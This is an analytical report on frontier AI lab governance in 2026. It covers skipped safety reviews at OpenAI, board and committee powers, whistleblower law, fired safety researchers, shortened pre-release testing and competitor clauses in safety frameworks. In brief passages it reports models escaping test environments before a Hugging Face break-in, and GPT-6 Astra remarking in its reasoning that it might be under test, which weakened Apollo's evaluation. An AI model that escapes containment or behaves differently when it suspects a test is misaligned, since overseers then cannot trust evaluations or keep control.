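OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal committee, reviewed new models before release. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported former CTO Murati's testimony that Altman had told her the legal department had cleared a new model to skip this review. A lawyer asked her whether he had been telling the truth, and she answered "no". She testified that she had made sure the model went through the review anyway.

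McCauley accused Altman of misrepresenting the lawyers' advice about the launch of GPT-4 Turbo, so she and Murati were probably describing the same episode. Musk's lawyer described a worse version to David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour. In that version, Altman released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review. Schizer said a board couldn't accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

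If Murati is right, the model was reviewed because a senior executive didn't take the chief executive's word for it, which is evidence that one person's standing can affect a launch. The written procedure alone had nearly failed, and Murati left OpenAI less than a year after the crisis.

In another lapse, Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 to users in India before the committee had finished its review. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes the release as part of the background to Altman's dismissal. Campbell told the court that the model posed no great risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". The reviews weren't very rigorous either. Toner said in a deposition, quoted in Lopatto's (2026) trial coverage for The Verge, that the committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash"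 over time.

OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's company, xAI. Altman rejected Musk's main charge, that OpenAI and Microsoft had in effect stolen a charity. He said OpenAI could raise the money it needed only through a for-profit structure, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that the jury sided with Altman and OpenAI and that Musk said he would appeal. The case was about OpenAI's change from charity to business, so the verdict doesn't settle whether Altman misled his directors about a safety review.

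### What the directors can do now

Campbell also worried that the directors who joined after the crisis lacked their predecessors' experience with safety. OpenAI has since put two specialists on the board's Safety and Security Committee, Zico Kolter (its chair) and Paul Christiano.

The committee's powers are greater than the Preparedness Framework suggests. OpenAI wrote the current framework before its restructuring in October 2025, when it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under those commitments, the committee belongs to the non-profit and can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release. It is also supposed to have a contractual right to approve company actions that concern safety and security. However, OpenAI hasn't published the contract, and Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside the company knows which actions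 it counts as concerning safety and security.

Kolter, the committee's chair, testified that it had "formally requested a delay of models" twice (Lopatto and Field, 2026, in The Verge). He said its requests for more data before a final review had delayed other models too, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best evidence that OpenAI's directors can contest a release, but it is the chair's own account. He didn't identify the models or the concerns, so it's unclear whether the delays were a few days for paperwork or stopped something dangerous.

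A short delay is also much easier to impose than a new chief executive. It gives employees no reason to leave, and a chief executive loses little by agreeing to it. Withholding a model that the company badly needed to sell would be a harder test of the committee's authority. If the chief executive defied them, the directors' last resort would be dismissal. OpenAI's board tried that in November 2023, and Sam Altman returned as chief executive within days, after most employees threatened to leave.

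The committee may also lack the means to find out when it should object. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have dedicated staff. When Taylor testified, he called the non-profit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". It isn't public whether the committee knew, before the break-in at Hugging Face, that models had been escaping their test environments. Not For Private Gain's members opposed the restructuring and tend to treat missing information as a bad sign, but OpenAI could answer most of their questions by publishing the contract and details of the committee's staffing.

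For a time, Kolter was the only director on the non-profit's board who did not also sit on the company's. OpenAI had promised to appoint a second such director by late October 2026. Christiano's appointment seems to fulfil that promise, because the OpenAI Foundation (the non-profit's current name) made him one of its own directors but only a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government body that evaluates frontier models, but will take no part there in matters involving OpenAI or in model evaluations.

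### Speaking publicly

In its early years, OpenAI was small enough for a researcher to challenge a co-founder in front of most of the staff. Joshua Achiam testified about a meeting in February 2018, when Musk was leaving and seemed to want to race DeepMind to AGI. Achiam said he objected that this was reckless and Musk called him a jackass. Musk denies calling him that. According to Lopatto and Field, Dario Amodei later gave Achiam a trophy for being "a jackass for safety". Because Musk was about to leave, he must have been easier to challenge than a chief executive who was staying.

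By 2024, OpenAI was using contracts to discourage criticism. That May, the news site Vox reported that departing employees had to promise never to disparage the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The terms also forbade them to mention the agreement. Altman said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken anyone's equity. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to do this and had his signature on them. OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't cancel their equity, and released them from the promise unless the company had made the same promise to them.

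In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six didn't give their names. In the letter, which VentureBeat reprinted in full, they asked AI companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism from staff, and to provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who reveal confidential information after other routes have failed.

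That last request is the hardest for a lab to accept, because an employee would decide whether the other routes had failed, and the information could help a rival or an attacker. But without it, a lab can treat almost any specific warning as a breach of confidence, since arguing that a model isn't ready usually requires saying what a test found.

That summer, members of the U.S. Senate wrote to OpenAI asking it to describe its policies against retaliation, its channels for whistleblowers, and whom those channels reported to. In October 2024, OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns, with a hotline that staff can use anonymously. Under the Preparedness Framework, employees can also use that policy to report that the company isn't following the framework. This satisfies part of what the thirteen asked for, but a report through the hotline stays inside the company unless somebody there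 decides to share it.

General warnings about AI now seem fairly safe for staff to make, and they can have an effect. After Anthropic insiders warned in September 2026 that AI could end humanity, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency". Objecting to a particular release is riskier. Staff can give a general warning without using confidential test results, and it doesn't oblige anyone to postpone a launch.

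### Talking to outside evaluators

An outside evaluator can hear about a problem without making it public. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) discusses independent reviews of whether a lab follows its own policy, and notes evidence from other industries that employees may tell a reviewer things they haven't told senior management. The paper also describes the security risk to the company, citing a study that found 247 security incidents involving third parties at public firms between 2000 and 2020. It suggests tracking which files reviewers read and appointing a staff member to manage contact with them.

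Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face incident. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Korbak along with Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager on the safety team. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal broke the story and reported that OpenAI accused the three of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

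The three dismissed employees published a four-page letter on 8 October to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and a council that advises on OpenAI's mission. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they denied communicating improperly with METR or telling The Information, a technology news site, about worries that OpenAI would find its new Astra model harder to monitor. They said that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's access, and said colleagues had become afraid to speak.

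Each of them also described the company's reasons. Korbak said OpenAI told him, in person but not in writing, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said OpenAI had given her access for recruiting work and its IT staff never acted on her request to remove it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its short-term corporate interests.

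OpenAI rejects that explanation. On 9 October, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported. The company said it couldn't do its work "without a high degree of trust". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations, and it didn't connect the dismissals with METR or Hugging Face.

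OpenAI's concern about secrecy is reasonable. Safety staff who investigate an incident like this one learn how the company's defences failed, and those who study monitoring learn how its newest models work. Both kinds of information would be valuable to an attacker or a competitor. Employees can also break a sensible rule while sincerely believing they are helping safety.

OpenAI hasn't said which policies the researchers broke, what the information was or who received it. The researchers' messages to METR aren't public either, so outsiders can't tell whether Korbak went beyond what his job allowed. Both sides may have good reasons for this, since companies usually keep the details of a dismissal private and the researchers might breach confidentiality by publishing their evidence. This was ordinary discipline if Korbak sent METR material he had no authority to share, but if he answered METR's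 questions more candidly than his managers liked, OpenAI punished him for making the investigation work.

The uncertainty could discourage staff. An employee who deals with METR knows that a colleague lost his job after doing the same, but doesn't know which rule to avoid breaking. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing what its staff may tell an outside evaluator, without discussing the three. It has not cut off METR, which took part in November's pilot of on-site assessments.

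Aschenbrenner's dismissal in April 2024 was similar in some ways. By his account, he had shared a brainstorming document with three outside researchers after checking it for sensitive material, and had earlier annoyed managers by sending the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI disputed his version, and Mowshowitz warned readers that they were hearing only one side. The two disputes show that sharing safety material outside the company can get an employee dismissed, even when the employee thinks it harmless. They don't prove that OpenAI uses its confidentiality rules against critics, since people who investigate safety problems also handle more secrets than most employees.

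In September 2026, a member of the U.S. Senate (2026) had already raised monitoring, one of the letter's main subjects, by asking OpenAI whether technical changes to Astra would weaken oversight of what its agents did and how they reasoned. A senator can demand an answer in public, which a researcher can't do. But the senator doesn't see the tests, so she or he still depends on someone inside OpenAI to say whether the answer is true.

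### What the law protects

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models from punishing employees who report that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and they must have reasonable cause to believe what they report. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

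They can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, their own superiors or a colleague with authority to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and report to their directors every quarter. The quarterly reports partly meet the request of the thirteen employees who wanted a way to reach the board. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by an expert group (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), had recommended clear whistleblower protections as a way to learn more than companies choose to disclose.

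| Objection | Does SB 53 protect it? |
|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the attorney general that a model poses a specific danger of mass casualties | Yes |
| A safety tester tells a manager that the company has broken its legally required framework | Yes |
| A product engineer with no safety duties reports the same breach | No, though California's general whistleblower law may |
| A safety tester says that a launch leaves too little time for testing, but no rule sets a minimum | Probably not |
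| A safety tester gives confidential results to METR or a journalist | No |
| An employee warns about bias or another harm far below the catastrophic level | No |

A company can also change how much the law protects by changing what it promises. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, and Not For Private Gain points out that this document omits several commitments in the Preparedness Framework, including the promise to stop further development at the Critical level and the Safety Advisory Group's role in deciding whether safeguards are sufficient. If leadership skipped one of those steps, an employee might be right that it broke company policy but have no breach of SB 53 to report.

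The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. They protect more kinds of people, including contractors, and allow disclosure to the press in some circumstances. But they too mainly protect people who report breaches of the law. The signatories of the 2024 letter had complained about this limit because many of the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal.

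Other employees have to rely on ordinary employment law. A former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank sued the company in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports that he says xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot Grok, including discriminatory bias. The filing gives only his side. Bias in a chatbot falls far short of SB 53's definition of a catastrophe.

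Formal protection may not be enough to persuade people to come forward. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, March 2026) examined 30 whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, drawn at random from public lists of notable cases. Only four (13%) reported anonymously. Between 17 and 20 suffered retaliation (57–67%), and between 13 and 17 suffered career harm (43–57%). The ranges reflect cases in which the researchers couldn't find out what happened.

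The sample is small, and it includes only famous cases in which the whistleblower eventually succeeded. Anonymous informants rarely become famous, so 13% is probably too low for whistleblowers in general. The figures for retaliation may be too high, since a dramatic punishment helps make a case well known. None of the 30 cases involved a frontier lab. Skilled people at these labs can find another job more easily than most, but they may give up valuable shares by leaving.

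Half of the whistleblowers made their first report to someone outside their organisation, and more than 80% made their last report to an outsider. People who get no result inside tend to look for someone more independent. A safety researcher at a lab in that position could easily turn to METR or a journalist, but SB 53 does not protect reports to either.

Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a share of any fine, perhaps 10–30%, as American financial regulators do. SB 53 has no such reward, and 30% of its $1 million maximum fine would be only $300,000. By comparison, Achiam had sold more than $10 million of OpenAI shares by the time he testified. A reward also wouldn't help a researcher who thinks a model needs another month of testing, because a company that launches it on schedule may not have broken any law.

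## Testing time and launch dates when a rival moves first

Competition could weaken safety work most directly by shortening testing. When a rival releases a strong model, a lab may bring its own launch forward and give testers fewer days. People have described at least eight episodes since 2022 in roughly these terms. In two of them there is good evidence that a lab sped up because of a rival, and in a third a member of the testing team confirmed that the schedule was too tight. No episode has public documents showing both that a lab moved its launch because of a rival and that the move cut testing short.

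The last column of the table rates the evidence that a rival hurried the lab. "Documented" means the evidence comes from a public statement or an internal document.

| Episode | Rival's move | Response | Testing time | Evidence of hurry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | Faster ethics reviews; Bard opens to the public 16 weeks later | No figures | Documented |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Google's conference is due the next day | OpenAI keeps to its launch date | One week for catastrophic risks; no earlier model to compare | Reported from unnamed sources |
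| DeepSeek, Jan 2025 | DeepSeek releases R1 | Altman moves up some OpenAI releases | No figures | Documented |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mar 2025 | None identified | Google publishes the model card three weeks late | No figures | Inferred from timing alone |
| OpenAI's testers, Apr 2025 | Competition in general | Shorter tests | Six months for GPT-4, days for some later models | Reported from unnamed sources |
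| GPT-4.1, Apr 2025 | None identified | OpenAI publishes no system card | No figures | Inferred from timing alone |
| "Code red", Dec 2025 | Gemini 3 tops the leaderboards | OpenAI launches GPT-5.2 after 23 days | No figures | Reported from unnamed sources |
| OpenAI, Sept 2026 | New models from Anthropic and Meta | Three launches in four weeks | Three days for one outside evaluator | Inferred from timing alone |

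### Google after ChatGPT

Google already had chatbots when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but it had kept them from the public. The New York Times reported in December that Google's management had declared a "code red". In January the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google set up a fast track called "Green Lane" for reviewing whether new AI products were fair and ethical, and planned to "recalibrate" how much risk it would accept. Google replied that it was still testing its AI internally to make sure it was helpful and safe. It announced its chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 and opened it to users in the United States and Britain on 21 March.

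That April, Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Google's head of AI governance had overruled reviewers who thought Bard wasn't ready. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who chose a limited experimental launch.

Google's own slides are good evidence that it loosened its review procedure, and the timing and the "code red" leave little doubt that it did so because a rival had moved first. But nobody has published how long a review took before and after Green Lane. The reviewers were worried about errors, bias and bad advice, so the episode provides little evidence about tests for catastrophic risks, which Google didn't yet have a framework for.

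### A week for GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's executives wanted to launch before Google. In the fullest account of the testing, published by the Washington Post in July 2024, three people said that safety staff had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet a date set by OpenAI's leaders. One of them said, "We basically failed at the process." The company invited employees to a launch party before the tests had begun.

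A member of the preparedness team, also speaking anonymously, gave the Post a milder account. He confirmed that the team had done its evaluations in a single week and said this was enough time to complete them, but acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed". The team had expected the problem, and in April it agreed with company leaders that OpenAI would launch an earlier, already tested version of GPT-4o if the new one produced alarming results. Staff held dry runs, booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to read the results. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners" and would allow more time in future.

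The fallback plan was a sensible precaution, and it makes the story less damning than the party alone suggests. It would have worked well if a test had clearly shown a problem, but it was less useful for an ambiguous result that needed another two weeks of investigation, because the launch date stayed fixed either way.

The testing also extended beyond that week. According to OpenAI's system card, which miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, outside red teamers worked on successive versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June, about ten weeks before the launch and six weeks after it. Some of the later work may have concerned the multimedia features that OpenAI held back in May. OpenAI published the card in August, almost three months after the launch.

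GPT-4o was the first big test of the Preparedness Framework, so no earlier launch shows how long the same evaluations would have taken without the rush. But William Saunders, a research engineer who had resigned from OpenAI that February, said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work to meet shipping dates. If he is right, the problem began before GPT-4o and didn't depend on one Google conference.

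### Launches after DeepSeek and Gemini 3

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that a week later Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said he would move up some of OpenAI's releases in response. No other lab leader has said so plainly that a rival changed the launch schedule. The day Altman said this, Steven Adler, a safety researcher, announced that he had left OpenAI. He wrote that even if a lab wants to be responsible, its rivals can cut corners to catch up, which "pushes all to speed up".

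Altman didn't say which releases he meant or how many days earlier they would launch. OpenAI launched o3-mini on 31 January, roughly on schedule. On 17 January, before R1 came out, Altman had announced that it would ship in about two weeks and that outside researchers had already tested it. Deep Research is more likely to have been moved up. OpenAI launched it on 2 February, six days after Altman's remark, and published its system card about three weeks later. But without the original launch date, this is only a suspicion.

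EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry*, a wiki based on other people's reporting, lists major releases by xAI, Google and Anthropic on 17, 18 and 24 November 2025. Altman sent OpenAI staff a "code red" memo after Google's Gemini 3 topped several leaderboards, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Unnamed insiders said that some employees had asked for a delay and that competitive pressure had prevailed. It isn't clear from the wiki whether they wanted the extra time for safety tests or to improve the product.

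Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters at the launch that the company had been working on GPT-5.2 for months and that the code red wasn't the reason it came out that week. Simo and the insiders could both be right, since a lab can spend months on a model and still release it a few weeks early.

In September 2026, OpenAI launched new products at what Gangwar called "breakneck speed" in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026). According to the change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra came out on the 3rd, the cheaper models GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the 22nd, and a set of always-on agents called dots on the 29th.

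OpenAI had rivals to worry about. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) reported the company's claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. But the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted figures from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that put Astra five points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index, and also behind a model that Meta had just released. He added that Astra did better on coding.

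But the only evidence that these rivals set OpenAI's dates is timing, which is poor evidence in such a crowded market. If a lab's competitors together release an important model every two weeks, every launch will come within two weeks of a rival's, whether or not anyone was reacting. The September products also needed different amounts of testing. Dots run on Astra, which OpenAI had already assessed, and Sol and Luna are less capable than Astra. OpenAI also slowed its work on Astra in August and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September, which a company that put speed above everything else would not have done.

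### From months to days

The broadest accusation came in April 2025, when eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups had recently had only days to evaluate new models (Investing.com, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). They also said the tests had become less thorough and had fewer resources. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and some researchers said OpenAI no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. One tester said this was a time for more caution.

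OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened its evaluations. When Obsolete asked about the report, a spokesperson pointed to the new version of the Preparedness Framework, which relies more on automated evaluations.

Eight sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and they probably describe a real decline, but the comparison with GPT-4 exaggerates it. OpenAI faced no comparable rival product in 2022, and it spent much of those six months training GPT-4 to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. It began recruiting outside experts seven months before the launch, but miclchen found no statement of how long each had access. But a GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. A team with a few days would probably miss such abilities, unless a test for them already existed.

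OpenAI launched o3, its next big release, five days after the article appeared. METR said it had three weeks to evaluate the model. OpenAI's system card gives 15 days, which is the same period if it means working days. The Financial Times wrote that some testers had less than a week. METR and the newspaper can both be right, because OpenAI decides separately how long each group gets. The EA Crux Project estimated that testing time for o3 fell by more than 95%, but it compared the longest figure for GPT-4 with the shortest for o3.

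### Late and missing system cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. Google published a six-page version three weeks later and a detailed report only in late June, according to the EA Crux Project. Sixty British politicians signed a letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its international commitments. Google answered that the first release was "experimental" and so didn't need the usual documents. People outside the company could use the model in the meantime, when a card would presumably have been most useful to them.

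OpenAI defended releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card by saying it wasn't a frontier model. CyberScoop reported that Jurinčić, a researcher at the security company SplxAI, objected to this, seeing little difference between frontier and other models when OpenAI itself kept comparing GPT-4.1 with its predecessor. His team found that safety instructions written for the older model worked less well on the new one, and needed four to five hours to write a good replacement. Many customers would have reused their old instructions, and a system card might have warned them about the problem.

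A lab can run an evaluation and never write it up, so a missing card doesn't prove that the tests weren't run. Haste could explain both cases. Another possible explanation is that each company had found a category ("experimental", "not frontier") that excused it from the work, and might have used it even without competitors. No one has produced evidence that a particular rival's release was the cause.

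OpenAI has since published its cards more punctually. The cards for GPT-6.2 and GPT-6 Astra both came out on launch day, though OpenAI had to correct the Astra card 19 days later because it had set up a health evaluation incorrectly.

### How long outside evaluators get

The best public figures on testing time are the lengths of time outside evaluators had access to a model, because both the lab and the evaluator know the dates and either can publish them. Most of the figures below come from a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model and only spot-checked. The Astra figures come from OpenAI and SecureBio.

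| Model | Launch | Evaluator | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | Sept 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Sept 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | Access 7 days before launch |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Nov 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
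| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | Apr 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sept 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | SecureBio | 18 days to final report |

These figures don't show a steady decline in testing time. METR got more time with OpenAI's models after early 2025, and SecureBio had more than twice as long with GPT-6.2 Astra as with GPT-5.5. The shortest testing periods are recent, but they involve different evaluators doing different work. Labs also don't publish every testing period, and they may be more willing to publish the longer ones.

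The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most serious risks, and nearly all the periods are shorter. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, or about 20 business days, but its evaluation took only three of those weeks. Anthropic gave some of the shortest periods on the list. That could mean competition affects careful labs too, or that Anthropic relies more on its own tests.

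Evaluators use extra time to design tests for the particular model and to repeat and debug them, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). With less time, they are more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Longer testing takes up the lab's staff time and may delay the launch.

Lack of time has twice limited Apollo Research's evaluations. It declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the experiments it needed would have taken too long to develop. The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes an Apollo evaluation that lasted three days and found little misbehaviour. But the model often mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test, and Apollo concluded that, with so little time, its results weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

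### Planned dates, automated tests and early versions

A launch that looks like a reaction to a rival may have been planned for months. Claude Opus 4.5 came out six days after Gemini 3, during that November's rush of releases. Britain's AI Security Institute had begun testing it five days before Gemini 3 appeared, so Anthropic was already preparing to launch. This rules out a sudden response to Google but not the influence of competition, since a lab can plan a date around a rival's launch. If the Wall Street Journal's sources are right, OpenAI chose GPT-4o's launch date this way.

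Automation is a good explanation for part of the fall in testing time. OpenAI estimates that part of its automated red teaming of Astra took the equivalent of 200,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip. On 10,000 chips, the same work would take 20 hours. A lab can also hire more human testers to work at the same time, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. Neither method helps much with a danger that nobody has thought to test for. OpenAI's evaluations missed failures in its long-running model in the summer of 2026, and running the same evaluations faster would not have caught them.

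Labs can also start testing early versions of a model, so a week with the final version may follow months of other testing. OpenAI told the Financial Times that the versions it tested were "basically identical" to those it launched. GPT-6.2 Astra was an exception, because OpenAI changed it after SecureBio's early findings. SecureBio then had a week with the updated versions before its final report, enough time to check the fix.

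Britain's AI Security Institute couldn't properly test the final configuration of GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said that it had dealt with a problem in the model's safeguards and that its own outside red teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every serious cyber jailbreak they had verified. The article argued that the public had only OpenAI's word for the model's safety. Total testing time can therefore be misleading. A rushed lab may keep the months of early work but cut testing in the last few days, when it is still changing the safeguards and has the least chance to check them.

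### Records that would settle the matter

The most useful record would be a lab's launch calendar with every change dated. OpenAI's would show whether the company moved up the date of GPT-5.2 in the days after Gemini 3 came out, which would mean it was reacting to Google, or had already fixed the date in October. It would also show which releases Altman moved up after R1.

An earlier launch date does not harm safety if the testers had already finished, so the date has to be compared with a dated test log. The log should list the tests the lab planned, the model version used in each, when each test started and ended, and which tests the lab shortened or dropped. For o3, such a log would show whether the Financial Times' sources lost important tests or only waiting time. Messages asking for a delay would help explain why the lab kept a date, particularly if the senders explained what the extra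 days were for.

Outsiders have only part of the record of testing times and launch dates. SecureBio's dates for GPT-6.2 Astra are a good example of what an evaluator can publish. METR gave similar dates for GPT-5, though OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. Each set of dates covers only one evaluator's work and leaves out the lab's internal tests. OpenAI must have most of the missing information for GPT-4o, since its preparedness team planned its tests weeks in advance.

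## Safety policies rewritten with competitors in mind

OpenAI and Anthropic both refer to competitors in their safety frameworks, which gives outsiders direct evidence of an influence they usually have to infer from the timing of a lab's decisions. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it lower its safeguards if another company releases a dangerous model without comparable protection. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, citing other developers' likely behaviour.

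### OpenAI's competitor clause

The clause applies when another developer builds or releases a model at OpenAI's High or Critical level without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI argues that such a model could raise the danger to the world so much that its own safeguards would achieve less. It may then lower the safeguards it requires in the same field, such as cybersecurity, on four conditions:

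- It has rigorously confirmed that the rival has done this.
- It judges that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism within a day, Fortune (2025) reported. The public acknowledgement is the most useful condition, because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has met it. The others depend largely on OpenAI's own judgment. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival isn't much of a constraint if the rival has no safeguards, since almost any filter would meet it. The framework also has no rule for restoring the original safeguards if the rival later fixes or withdraws its model.

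In biology, at least, OpenAI decides which of its models count as High by comparing them with the tools available in 2021, so a rival's release can't change that classification. It can only affect how well OpenAI guards a model classified as High.

Rivals can also influence a launch even when OpenAI doesn't invoke the clause. The Safety Advisory Group considers rivals' models, and any public evidence of their safeguards, when it judges OpenAI's own, and the four conditions don't apply to this comparison.

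The clause appears to still be in force. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the framework rewrite it announced in August 2026, and when it confirmed Astra's Critical rating on 1 September, it linked to the April 2025 update. There is no well-known case of OpenAI invoking the clause, and with Astra it required stronger safeguards.

OpenAI can lower its requirements more simply by changing the framework. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and leadership decides whether to adopt them, regardless of what rivals have done. OpenAI may not even need to change the text. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical forum post about the 2025 version, argued that the framework was too vague about how much assurance OpenAI needed and so "isn't much of a commitment". With that much room for interpretation, OpenAI will rarely need an explicit exception.

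### Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. The policy sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels and required higher levels for more dangerous models. In a passage that PC Gamer quoted, Anthropic originally wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outran its safety procedures. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also describes the old policy as a commitment to pause.

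Anthropic could always revise the policy, and it had warned that it might give up key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Its rules therefore took competitors into account before version 3, so the idea can't have originated with OpenAI's clause. But many people outside the company thought the commitments were binding, and some critics recall employees telling them so.

Anthropic had also narrowed the policy before without mentioning competitors. In May 2025 it decided that models at its third safety level didn't need protection from theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the dangers at that level came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards, and that few employees were capable of stealing a model. Both arguments are about the threat and would apply equally to a lab with no competitors.

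Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 24 February 2026, restructures the policy to separate what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

The gap between what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for every lab depends on the danger. For models that could help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its existing protections and expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry. The gap is much wider for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that every lab make a strong argument that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use such models to cause a catastrophe, and that security reach roughly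 the fourth of five levels defined by the think tank RAND. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical AI development work, test its models' alignment systematically, improve its internal attacks on its safeguards, and publish the results with outside review. A company could complete all of these substantial projects and still fall short of the recommended standard.

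Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Semafor cited an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executive of Google DeepMind had also recently suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

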